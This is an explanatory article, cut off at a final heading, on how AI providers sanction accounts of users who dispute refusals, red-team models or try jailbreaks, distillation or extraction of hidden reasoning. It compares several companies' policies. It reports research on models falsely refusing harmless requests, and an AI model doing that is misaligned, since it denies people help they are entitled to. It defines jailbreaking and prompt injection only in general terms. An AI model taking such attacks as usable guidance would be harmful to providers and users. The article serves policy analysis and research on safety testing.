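# Account sanctions for users who argue with or test AI safety behaviour

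## What are account sanctions, and which users do they have to tell apart?

An account sanction is a measure that an AI provider takes against a user, whereas a refusal or a filter affects a single answer. The provider, which offers a model through an app or a developer interface, may warn the user, slow the account down, withdraw a feature, or suspend or permanently close the account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of all kinds between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Some of the conduct that providers look for closely resembles what critics and independent safety researchers do.

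Suppose three people ask a model how a well-known computer worm spread, and the model refuses all three. Each replies with nearly the same message, pointing out that textbooks explain this worm and asking why the model refused and whether a different wording would have got an answer. Hanna teaches computing and thinks the refusal is wrong. Joel, a doctoral student, is measuring how consistently the model refuses, and his message is one of several thousand that a script will send overnight. Piet wants the information so that he can build a worm.

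These three are invented, but Hanna and Joel have real counterparts. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) describes false refusals, in which models turn down harmless requests that look like harmful ones, as a well-documented side effect of safety training and filtering. To find out how erratic these refusals are, the researchers took 2,000 questions from existing test sets, reworded each five times, and kept only the rewordings that three automatic moderation tools, taken together, scored in the middle of the risk scale. They then put about 10,700 prompts to each of several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which refused 409 of them. To the provider, work like this probably looks like thousands of near-duplicate requests that are all borderline, which is why the researchers chose them.

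Researchers also have reason to repeat harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, twenty times each, and found that between 18 and 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, got different decisions on different tries. A single try can therefore be misleading. Larsen tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no provider could have stopped the tests by closing an account. But Larsen used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to grade the answers, so the harmful material still went to a closed model (one that outsiders can use but not download).

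### Disagreement, red-teaming and extraction

Hanna's conduct is good-faith disagreement because she contests a model's refusal or view to persuade, understand or criticise, not to obtain forbidden material. A good explanation of the refusal might satisfy her completely but would be of no use to Piet.

Joel is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find and report its flaws. His red-teaming is mild, since he counts a needless refusal as a flaw just as much as a harmful answer. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI" (quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). Joel has no such collaboration. He also doesn't need special skills to count as a red-teamer.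 *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes between experts, automated systems and members of the public, and requires the public only to find failures the experts would not think of.

Red-teaming resembles abuse by design. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), describes the method as "emulating real-world attacks", so a good test should look something like an attack. The differences between a tester and an abuser lie mostly outside the message. IBM (2025), in a policy on security research, asks that the researcher's sole purpose be to test or investigate a flaw, that the work avoid harm, and that the findings serve mainly to make the system or its users safer. A provider could not confirm any of these conditions from one message from Joel.

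Piet is attempting adversarial extraction, which means trying to get from a model what its provider withholds. He wants forbidden content. An input meant to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent is called a jailbreak. Other extractors want hidden text, either the reasoning a model writes before its answer, where the provider conceals it, or the standing instructions that a provider or business places before the user's conversation. Still others want to reproduce the model's abilities, so they collect its answers in bulk and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists both jailbreaking and unauthorised distillation as abuse of its platform.

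Which innocent users resemble abusers depends on what the abusers want. Someone seeking forbidden content argues with refusals, and so does Hanna. Someone seeking the model's hidden reasoning asks why it answered as it did, which is also one of the most natural questions for a puzzled user to ask. Distillation may involve only ordinary requests in large numbers, a pattern that Joel's overnight script also fits. A provider that gets better at telling Hanna from Piet therefore doesn't automatically get better at telling Joel from a company copying its model.

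### From a blocked answer to a closed account

Providers have a range of measures to choose from, here in rough order of severity.

| Measure | What happens | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked output | A filter stops or limits one answer | The output |
| Ended conversation | One chat closes and the account stays open | The conversation |
| Warning | The provider notifies the user of a possible violation | The person |
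| Throttling | The provider slows or caps the account's requests | The person |
| Loss of a model or feature | The account works, but without some capability | The person |
| Suspension | The user loses access for a limited time or during a review | The person |
| Termination | The provider closes the account permanently | The person |

The step from ending a conversation to issuing a warning is important because the provider, having judged only some text, begins to judge the user. Anthropic states that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. OpenAI's help page on warnings, suspensions and closures also distinguishes the later steps, saying that a warning is not a suspension and that a temporary suspension does not mean the account is permanently closed. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked answer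 as the typical response in ChatGPT, sometimes with a bar on sharing the chat, and reserves bans for "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances.

Several measures fall between filtering outputs and sanctioning accounts. OpenAI runs extra automated checks on some requests about cybersecurity or biology. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems consider risky, those checks can extend to everything it sends to certain models, whatever the subject. The checks are temporary, and OpenAI tells users that seeing a notice about them does not mean it has found a violation. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and acknowledges that its detection produces both false positives and false negatives. Both companies' measures take the form of output filters, but two people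 can send the same message and get different treatment because of what they sent earlier. It is therefore more accurate to count these measures as light sanctions on a person.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its coding tool Codex, acknowledged the drawback of account-level checks. Affected accounts could regain the model GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access, a programme that vets users for cybersecurity work, but OpenAI recognised that joining would not suit everyone. It planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

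Sanctions can't quite be ranked on a single scale of severity, because they affect users in different ways. An account-level check delays every request without implying that the user did anything wrong. A warning leaves the user's access unchanged, but OpenAI may restrict or close the account if violations continue, so the user's next mistake can have more serious consequences.

For developers, some of the steps have a timetable. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which were introduced with GPT-5 and currently target risky biology and chemistry, the company may first delay an answer while it runs another check. If a customer repeatedly crosses a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the customer loses access to the model. Google's *Additional usage policies* for its Gemini models list similar steps: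 an email asking what the customer is doing, then usage limits, a temporary suspension, and, as a last resort for serious violations, account closure.

Users are not guaranteed to face these sanctions in order of severity. Anthropic writes that on suspicion of a violation it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access, but it does not commit to using these options in sequence. OpenAI offers a warning and a chance to correct the problem only for some violations. There are good reasons for this latitude, since a warning alone would be an inadequate response to someone planning a murder. It also means that a user who has never had a warning cannot infer that the account is safe.

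### What a ban takes away

What a user loses depends on the kind of account. A consumer account belongs to one person, who talks to the model through an app, and the main loss is the stored work. In a forum post titled *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student described losing discussions of papers, debugging threads and experiment notes in a suspension in June 2026. In November of that year, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* collected similar complaints about inaccessible chats and memories, some from subscribers paying $200 a month. These are users' own reports, and nobody has verified them. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned users can still log in to export their data or delete the account, although the company may restrict the export depending on the violation. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited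 Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's Google account, which for many people also holds their mail and files.

Joel would need an API account, which lets a developer's software send requests directly to the model. Customers pay for what they use, often in advance. One of them reported losing access soon after buying credit, in a post titled *OpenAI deactivated my account after I added $5,780 in credits*. For a researcher, the larger loss may be the experiment. A ban halfway through would leave Joel with half a data set, and a lesser sanction could do more damage if he didn't notice it. If the provider tightened the filters on his account, the same question might get an answer on Monday and a block on Thursday, and he would mistake the effect of the new filters for inconsistency in the model.

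Many API customers serve users of their own, with whom the provider has no direct contact. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stands for the individual end user. This lets OpenAI block one user without blocking the others, though it says it cannot currently unblock an identifier. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer that sends no identifiers may temporarily lose access to a model for its entire organisation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises customers to warn, throttle or suspend their own repeat offenders, so the customer may end up imposing the sanction. One British developer, in a post titled *Account Deactivated in Error* (2026), reported losing both API access and a personal ChatGPT subscription, and suspected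 that end users had caused the deactivation.

A sanction on an organisation's account can affect members who did nothing wrong. Anthropic tells members that their own account may be in good standing while the organisation is on hold. It also counts API customers' violations across the whole API account, so researchers in a laboratory that shares an account also share its warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, and some 60 employees lost access to the assistant, its integrations and their conversation histories. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that the outage lasted 15 hours, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO and Issues Warning* also described the suspension as a false positive, meaning that there had been no violation. As far as anyone has reported, Belo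 was not doing safety research, but if Joel ran his script on his university's shared account, his colleagues would face the same risk.

### Why providers police, and why outsiders need accounts

Providers have strong reasons to act quickly against users like Piet. Some misuse ends in injury or death, and OpenAI says that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Governments may also hold the provider responsible for what users manage to extract. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the two models in June 2026 after the US government barred it from giving foreigners access. *US Orders Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the company as saying it understood that a single potential jailbreak lay behind the order. Anthropic objected that other models offered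 the same capability and that a narrow flaw should not force the recall of a widely used product. This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute, but a provider that has been through such an episode has a motive to worry about people who find jailbreaks as well as people who exploit them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, as Larsen did, but most people can examine a closed model only by holding an account and sending it messages, and the model's maker decides who keeps an account. Shayne Longpre and seven co-authors, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2024, argued that terms meant to deter malicious users also restrict safety research, and that the prospect of losing an account may by itself dissuade researchers who need it for other work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, drawing on the same research project, reported that none of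 seven leading developers then offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. The project was campaigning for such protection, and company policies have changed since. Outsiders' dependence on providers does not rest on any particular policy, though, because even a provider that enforces its rules in good faith still decides which outsiders may keep looking for faults in its own product.

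## What do providers' published rules forbid?

AI providers usually put their rules in two documents. A usage policy lists forbidden uses, and the terms of service make that list binding, so a user who breaches the policy also breaches a contract. The provider can then close the account or take legal action, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024).

Several of these documents are new. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reports in *Anthropic API Usage Policy* that Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Users of the two companies' apps also accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) or OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). xAI, the maker of the Grok models, now operates as SpaceXSI. It issued its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) in August and its *Terms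 of Service* (2026) in October.

Google's rules are harder to find. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, 2026) found separate terms for the Gemini API, Google's APIs in general and generative AI, and thought users would struggle to tell which applied. Google's ban on jailbreaking is in another document, its general terms of service, which ConductAtlas quotes.

All four companies forbid users to get round safeguards, and all four restrict distillation.

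| Provider | Ban on bypassing safeguards | Exception for authorised testing | Ban on distillation | Sanctions | Promise of advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if intentional | Prior authorisation from Anthropic | Yes, for any AI model, unless authorised | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension, termination | No; may act without notice |
| OpenAI | Yes, along with "unsolicited safety testing" | Case-by-case approval of specific partners | Yes, for models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's | Warning, suspension, termination, deletion of the account | No general promise |
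| Google | Yes | Google's own testing programmes; possible exceptions for educational or scientific purposes | Yes, for machine-learning models in general | Limits on AI products or on the Google account, suspension, termination | Yes, "when reasonably possible" |
| SpaceXSI | Yes, along with "adversarial prompting" | Membership of an official red team, or written consent | Yes | Suspension, termination, deletion of the account | No; may act without notice |

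These are mainly the terms for individual users, and OpenAI and SpaceXSI have partly different ones for Europe.

Davidson and colleagues also examined the rules of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as of November 2025, and found its list of prohibited uses shorter and less specific than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. DeepSeek does have rules against abusing its platform, and the researchers often found that rules of this kind ban breaching guardrails and evading an earlier ban. DeepSeek's shorter list is not necessarily more lenient, because testers have to guess what its general terms cover and any dispute with the company is handled in Hangzhou.

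### Anthropic's rule on guardrails

Anthropic does not allow users to intentionally "bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" in its products "without prior authorization". Its two examples are getting around the sign-up or login process and instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, for instance by jailbreaking or prompt injection (planting instructions in material the model will read).

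The rule covers only someone who gets past a guardrail "intentionally", which excludes accidents but includes deliberate bypassing for a good reason, because the user need only intend the bypass, not harm. It is therefore unclear whether Hanna, the computing teacher whose question about a worm the model refused, would break the rule by rewording the question until Claude answers. She would be deliberately getting past a restriction, though one she believes misfired. Her output would be harmless, but Anthropic mentions harmful outputs only as an example of bypassing and doesn't specify whether a mistaken refusal counts as a guardrail.

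Anthropic says that encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation. This covers her first message and should cover many of the thousands that Joel, the doctoral student, sends by script, but it does not cover whatever a user does next to get round the block.

Anthropic's exception for security research does not let Joel try to bypass Claude's guardrails without permission. The exception covers research, testing and tool development on systems that the tester owns or operates, or has the owner's authorisation to test. A shopkeeper, for example, may use Claude to look for holes in her own website. The exception also covers work within an authorised bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws, or a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how they may look for flaws and report them. But Anthropic limits the exception to "this section", meaning its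 ban on compromising computers and networks. The ban on bypassing Claude's guardrails is in a different section, on abuse of the platform, and has no such exception. Even if the exception applied there, Joel would still need Anthropic's authorisation, because Claude runs on Anthropic's systems.

The policy names verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences but gives no general procedure for authorising tests of guardrails. It invites anyone who thinks an output is inaccurate, biased or harmful to report it. A user who comes across a harmful answer by chance can report it safely, but a user who deliberately sought one may have to describe their own breach of the policy to report it.

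Using Claude to test another company's model can also break Anthropic's rules. Its rules on fraud and abuse ban "actions or behaviors that circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms". Read literally, this covers a researcher who asks Claude to draft jailbreaks for a rival's chatbot, and this rule does not mention authorisation from either company.

Anthropic can now sanction users on the suspicion that they may have broken its policy, which is a lower threshold than it used to have. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) provided for action "if we discover that your product or usage violates" its policies. OpenAI's terms apply when OpenAI "determines" that there was a breach, and SpaceXSI's use the same word but add "at our sole discretion". The difference in wording may matter less than it seems, since no outsider checks what a company has determined. Still, suspicion is a reasonable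 basis for a warning or a closer look but a poor one for closing an account, and Anthropic's policy applies the same threshold to both.

### Output, intent and permission

A provider can define a violation by what the user tries to obtain, why they want it, or whether the provider agreed. Existing rules mix these three criteria, each of which would classify Hanna, Joel and Piet, who wants to build a worm, differently.

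Anthropic's ban on creating malware covers outputs and their use. Piet breaks it when he asks for working code. But all three users sent the same question, which covers only textbook material, so at that point the rule applies to them equally and probably none of them has broken it. If the provider waits for Piet to ask for code, it gets better evidence but has less time to stop him. Joel could break the same rule if he moved from borderline questions to plainly harmful ones, as Larsen did with open-weight models, because a forbidden answer is just as usable when a tester obtained it.

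Intent to do harm would separate the three correctly, because only Piet has any, but the provider can't observe it. Google comes closest to considering a user's purpose. It says it may make exceptions to its generative AI policy on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. Hanna could appeal to the educational ground and Joel to the scientific one. However, exceptions are at Google's discretion, and the policy offers no way to request one beforehand. Joel could cite the scientific ground after a sanction, but he couldn't safely plan a study around it.

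Permission is much easier to establish. Anthropic can check its own records to see whether it authorised a test, and nothing Joel or Piet types will change the answer. Joel has no authorisation, so he breaches the clause once he deliberately gets past a guardrail, even though he holds a university post, asks harmless questions and plans to report the results. Davidson and colleagues reach the same conclusion about studies of how easily users can breach guardrails: such work, "red-teaming or not, would be prohibited despite its importance".

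A ban on bypassing safeguards changes fairly little for users like Piet, since making malware is a violation however he gets the code. It does let the provider act on the attempt without establishing what he meant to do with the answer. The ban makes the most difference to people who bypass a safeguard but want nothing else that the policy forbids. They presumably include many testers, hobbyists and frustrated users.

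The best reason for relying on permission is that stated motives are easy to fake. Piet can call himself a doctoral student and copy Joel's message. If claiming a research purpose were enough to avoid a sanction, abusers would claim one too. Providers' procedures for granting access fit this reasoning, because they depend on facts a company can check outside the chat. OpenAI says that when it considers an exception to its usage policies, it reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. Computer security has long worked on a similar basis. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that a red team in that field is "a group authorized to emulate an adversary's attack".

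This reason supports checking who testers are and what they are doing, but it doesn't show that each of them needs individual approval in advance from the company whose product they are testing. Anthropic's exception for security research covers work within a vulnerability disclosure policy, which can serve as standing permission for anyone who follows its conditions. A provider could also ask Joel for his research protocol after his account attracted attention. That would take more of the provider's staff time, and Piet, posing as Joel, could carry on in the meantime.

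### "Unsolicited safety testing" and "adversarial prompting"

OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards" and, as a separate item, "unsolicited safety testing". A tester can break the second rule without getting past any safeguard. OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing", which could mean testing OpenAI's own models uninvited, using those models to test someone else's system uninvited, or both.

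The same policy also allows people to use OpenAI's models for research and "model evaluation and benchmarking", provided that they stay "within these boundaries". This permission appears under the heading on training and developing models, so "these boundaries" most naturally refers to the limits on distillation, and it is unclear whether the permission overrides the ban on unsolicited testing. Joel's project is benchmarking because it counts refusals over a fixed set of questions, but it is also safety testing because refusing is a safety behaviour. He would have to ask OpenAI how it classifies the project, and if OpenAI invited him to go ahead, the testing would no longer be unsolicited.

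SpaceXSI's wording raises a similar problem. It lists "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" as ways of harming its service, with no exception there. A later clause prohibits users from circumventing safeguards unless they belong to an official red team or have official written consent. Someone with that consent may presumably also use adversarial prompts, but the policy doesn't say so. It also doesn't define adversarial prompting, which could easily include Joel's reworded questions. Google's general terms prohibit the same three techniques but attach the exception directly to them, with the phrase "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs".

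The type of account matters as well. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid access by bot or script except through an API key or where Anthropic explicitly allows it, and OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to extract output automatically. Joel's script would therefore break the rules on an ordinary chat account whatever questions it asked, whereas automation is normal use on an API account. If Anthropic then banned him and he borrowed a colleague's account to finish the study, he would break the rules again. The colleague would also break them, because Anthropic forbids people to give a banned user access.

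### How far the bans on distillation extend

Suppose Joel uses the answers he has collected to train a small classifier, a program that only labels texts as refusals or answers. OpenAI would probably allow this, because it bans using its models or their outputs to train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for using outputs to train "an AI model", whatever its size or purpose, so a strict reading includes the classifier. Google's general terms are similarly broad and cover machine-learning models and "related AI technology". SpaceXSI forbids developing "machine learning models or any products or services that compete with SpaceXSI", and it is unclear whether "that compete" applies to the models too.

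OpenAI's ban covers a narrower purpose but lists specific methods. Under the version in force since November 2026, a user may not use OpenAI's models to write training tasks, score or rank another model's answers during training, or select its training data, if the result is meant as a substitute. The ban applies even to someone who doesn't train the final model. It also applies when outputs from an evaluation are "later used or supplied" for such training. If Joel publishes his transcripts so that others can check his results, a competitor could download them. Ordinary publication is probably safe, because the ban seems to require that he supply them for training, but OpenAI does not say so.

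OpenAI explains that training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This is a real safety argument whatever the trainer's motives, but it does not fully explain where OpenAI has drawn the line. The ban evidently protects OpenAI's business as well as the public, because a competitor that copied the abilities and built stronger safeguards would still break it. Someone who trained a risky model that was no substitute for OpenAI's would not break this particular rule.

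OpenAI applies a different test to its models' hidden reasoning, in which a violation depends on the user's method as well as on what the user wants to see. Users may not try to extract "protected reasoning" by unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumventing safeguards.

### How the wording changed

In January 2022, before chatbots became popular, Google's *Terms of Service* already forbade "bypassing our systems or protective measures", in the same sentence as hacking and spamming. By March 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* also forbade users to bypass the features that block harmful content, or to use its generative AI services to develop machine-learning models. Google has since added jailbreaking by name to its general terms.

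Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) banned developers from building competing models, which is narrower than a ban on building machine-learning models in general. Developers could not bypass the safety features, but they could lower some safety settings where this was "necessary and appropriate" for their purpose, subject to possible review by Google. A tester who lowered a filter through the official setting was therefore in a better position under these terms than one who got the same answer through clever wording.

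Anthropic banned distillation before it explicitly banned bypassing guardrails. By September 2023 its rules prohibited using prompts and results to train an AI model, which it called "model scraping", with no exception for authorised work. Those rules had no clause on bypassing guardrails. The closest was a ban on interfering with Anthropic's products or affecting them negatively, which would cover a jailbreak only if read very broadly. Anthropic added the explicit ban on bypassing, and the possibility of authorisation for both activities, between that version and the current one.

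xAI did things in the opposite order. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from January of that year, already told users not to circumvent safeguards unless they were on an official red team or had "our official blessing", but it did not mention distillation. By August 2026 the blessing had become written consent, and SpaceXSI had added distillation, jailbreaking and adversarial prompting to the list. The change is useful to an approved tester, who can produce a document if someone later questions the work. It is less useful to a tester who had been relying on a friendly word from an employee.

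OpenAI's changelog shows that the company once relied on permission far more than it does now. Developers used to have to register their applications and, until October 2022, wait for approval. In November 2022 OpenAI dropped registration and said it would monitor for violations by automated and manual means. It has since brought back approval for particular groups, and the latest revision requires it for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. According to the changelog, that revision covers model training, children and teenagers, high-stakes uses, national security and law enforcement, and services that provide this kind of access. The changelog's description doesn't mention safety testing, which suggests that the ban on unsolicited testing is older.

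An earlier version of Google's generative AI policy forbade users to "intentionally drive the model" to act against its policies. The December 2024 version instead refers to "manipulating the model" and no longer mentions intention. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update introduced no new policies and did not change how it enforces them, so the new wording does not necessarily remove a protection for people who break the rules by accident.

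### Written powers and actual enforcement

Providers give themselves more power in these documents than they are likely to use. SpaceXSI reserves the right to suspend a user's access for any reason, "or no reason where permitted by applicable law". OpenAI may close an account if it determines that the person's use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A paper showing that Claude refuses harmless questions at random might well embarrass Anthropic, so Joel's research could in theory break this rule. Users also agree that Anthropic need not prove actual damage to seek a court order against a breach of its usage rules. These clauses are not evidence that any provider has used them against a researcher.

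There is much less evidence of what providers actually do. Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models' *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported on ten leading developers, using data collected for a transparency index in 2023. All ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Companies have published more since then. OpenAI, for example, now lists attempts to bypass safeguards among the reasons for a warning, says that circumventing security controls may lead to account closure, and tells users that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself mean permanent closure. These policy descriptions still don't show how many testers received a warning or lost an account.

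A provider may also enforce less than it promises. Davidson and colleagues describe how people used Grok in late 2025 and early 2026 to make sexualised images of women and children. xAI had said it would suspend users for this, but in January 2026 the researchers reported that the practice was continuing and that little had been done to stop it.

Researchers such as Anonto and colleagues have tested closed models and published the results, so the written bans don't prevent all such work. But past tolerance gives a researcher no legal protection, because OpenAI and Anthropic both state that failing or delaying to enforce a term does not waive their right to enforce it later. If Joel's first study brings no warning, that tells him something about how the provider behaves, but it doesn't give him the right to run a second one.

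## Can a user be sanctioned for arguing with a model, asking how it reasons or insulting it?

Anthropic has no rule against disagreeing with Claude or asking how it reasons, but it has prohibited prolonged cruelty towards the model since 12 November 2026. OpenAI doesn't forbid asking about a model's reasoning either. But in September 2024 it threatened to cut off some users' access to a model when they said they had done little more than mention the subject.

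### Arguing with a refusal

Anthropic forbids dozens of uses, from malware to fake reviews, but not arguing with Claude or telling it that it is wrong. At OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI, the closest rules are the bans on bypassing safeguards. SpaceXSI's ban on "adversarial prompting" would be the easiest to stretch to cover a stubborn argument, because the term is undefined.

What happens when an argument succeeds is less clear. Suppose Hanna, the computing teacher, tells Claude that the worm she is asking about is in every textbook on network security, and Claude reconsiders and answers. She may have got round a guardrail, or she may have given the model a good reason to change its mind. Which description fits depends on how open to persuasion the developer wants the model to be. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on this.

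OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, in May 2024. It includes the example of a user who believes the Earth is flat. The model should state the scientific consensus and, if the user keeps trying to convert it, reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and offer help with something else. In later versions, OpenAI tells its models not to change their stance solely to agree with the user.

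Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character the company wants the model to have, sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should keep to these even when it finds an argument against them interesting and plausible. On most other matters, it should weigh the context and reasons a user offers, while resisting persistent pressure meant to unsettle its values. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) points out that the constitution also uses the phrase "conscientious objector" to describe how Claude should handle requests it finds ethically wrong. A conscientious objector declines to take part but doesn't punish the person who asked.

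This guidance favours Hanna. If Anthropic wants Claude to respond to good reasons, a user who supplies a true and relevant one has used the model as intended. Piet, who wants to build a worm, could make the same argument and claim to be a teacher. If he succeeded, it would be a bypass because he lied, but Claude could not tell that from the conversation.

A model that refuses a request may grant it on a later try, so a user trying to get past its safeguards and one who merely disagrees with it can both leave a long record of refusals and renewed requests. Anthropic could therefore warn Hanna by mistake even though no rule forbids what she did, especially since it needs only a suspicion to act. Outsiders would struggle to confirm that anyone had lost an account for disagreement alone, because users may not know which message the provider objected to, and those who argue with a refusal have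 often also repeated the refused request.

### The o1 warnings of September 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, code-named Strawberry, in September 2024. Both models worked through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI hid this reasoning and showed users only a summary, which a second model wrote.

Almost at once, users who had asked about the hidden reasoning began posting warnings they had received from OpenAI. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that the company told them it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards". It asked them to "halt this activity" and wrote that further violations "may result in loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". Landymore calls this a threat to ban users, but the quoted warning mentions only losing access to one model, not to the whole ChatGPT account.

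Users disagreed about what had set off the warnings. One, who posts as thebes, reported getting the email after any mention of "reasoning trace". Others believed the word "reasoning" was enough. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, got a warning inside the chat after telling the model *not* to reveal anything about its reasoning trace. PC Gamer (2024) took this as fairly concrete evidence that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context.

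These few social media posts can't establish exactly how OpenAI's system worked. Goodside's is the most informative, because the instruction was the opposite of an attempt at extraction. The system produced a false positive, whether it was matching phrases or making a subtler judgement.

Ars Technica reported that the recipients of OpenAI's warnings included Marco Figueroa, who ran Mozilla's bug bounties for generative AI. Figueroa complained that the warning hindered safety research on the model, but also wrote that it had arrived after a series of jailbreaks. His experience is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI punished simple curiosity, though it suggests that the warnings reached people who test models for a living and that his position at Mozilla did not protect him from one.

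OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the model's reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring it. The third reason is about safety. OpenAI wanted to check the unfiltered reasoning for signs of trouble, and that reasoning might include material that broke OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI would have to clean up the reasoning before publishing it, and the edited version would reveal less about how the model had reached its answer. The competitive reason overlaps with the concern about distillation.

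Both are reasons to conceal the reasoning, but they are weaker reasons to warn people who ask about it. If someone asked once, the model could have declined to answer and nothing would have leaked. A warning makes more sense for someone who tries repeatedly, because one of the attempts might succeed. If the users' reports are right, OpenAI treated a mention of the subject as an attempt to extract the reasoning.

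The developer Simon Willison objected to the concealment itself, writing that interpretability and transparency were "everything to me" and that hiding key details of how the model had handled his prompt felt like "a big step backwards". Landymore adds that the policy left more of the responsibility for making the model safe with OpenAI and created a problem for red-teamers. Someone testing o1 could see that it had given a bad answer but had only a summary to help them work out why.

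### Asking about reasoning in 2026

A user who simply asks ChatGPT how it reached an answer does not appear to break OpenAI's current rule on "protected reasoning", which covers only extraction by methods such as circumventing safeguards. But OpenAI's emails in 2024 also accused people of circumventing safeguards, so the current wording would prevent similar accusations only if OpenAI's detection systems, or the staff who review their results, no longer treat a question as circumvention.

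Anthropic has no rule about asking Claude how it reasons, so Hanna can ask why it refused her, and ask again if the explanation makes no sense. Joel, the doctoral student, is at greater risk of a sanction because thousands of scripted questions about Claude's reasoning could look like distillation.

### Anthropic's clause on cruelty

Anthropic announced a new version of its usage policy on 8 October 2026. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarified existing rules, but the company also wanted "to address abusive behavior toward our models". A new clause forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It comes last in a list that also covers bullying, the promotion of suicide, intimate images made without consent, and the glorification of animal cruelty.

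The announcement is much more reassuring than the clause. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), Anthropic said the ban would apply only in "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) quotes the exceptions in full: "common versions of user frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research". The exceptions therefore cover someone who swears at Claude for breaking their code and a novelist writing about the torture of a robot. "Pushback" covers Hanna, even if she loses her temper.

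Anthropic says its main means of enforcement will be Claude's ability to end a conversation. It introduced this feature in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then its most capable models. The feature now applies on Claude.ai and in the programming tool Claude Code.

Claude is supposed to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It should not end one if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. The feature has always covered more than insults. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes it as a response to people who repeatedly try to get harmful or abusive content, and says it takes effect after several refusals.

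Hanna could therefore lose the conversation by arguing about a refusal, if Claude mistook her textbook question for a harmful one and she kept repeating it. She couldn't send another message in that conversation, but she could immediately start a new one from the same account, as Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions* confirms. Anthropic also lets users edit an earlier message, which opens a new branch of the old conversation and saves much of the work in it.

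Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often Claude ends a conversation. The company said in 2025 that the vast majority of users would never see it happen, but Goa notes that it has published no figures to support this. The Decoder's reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation and failed. One informal attempt is weak evidence of the rate, though it suggests the feature is not especially sensitive.

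### Why Anthropic protects its models

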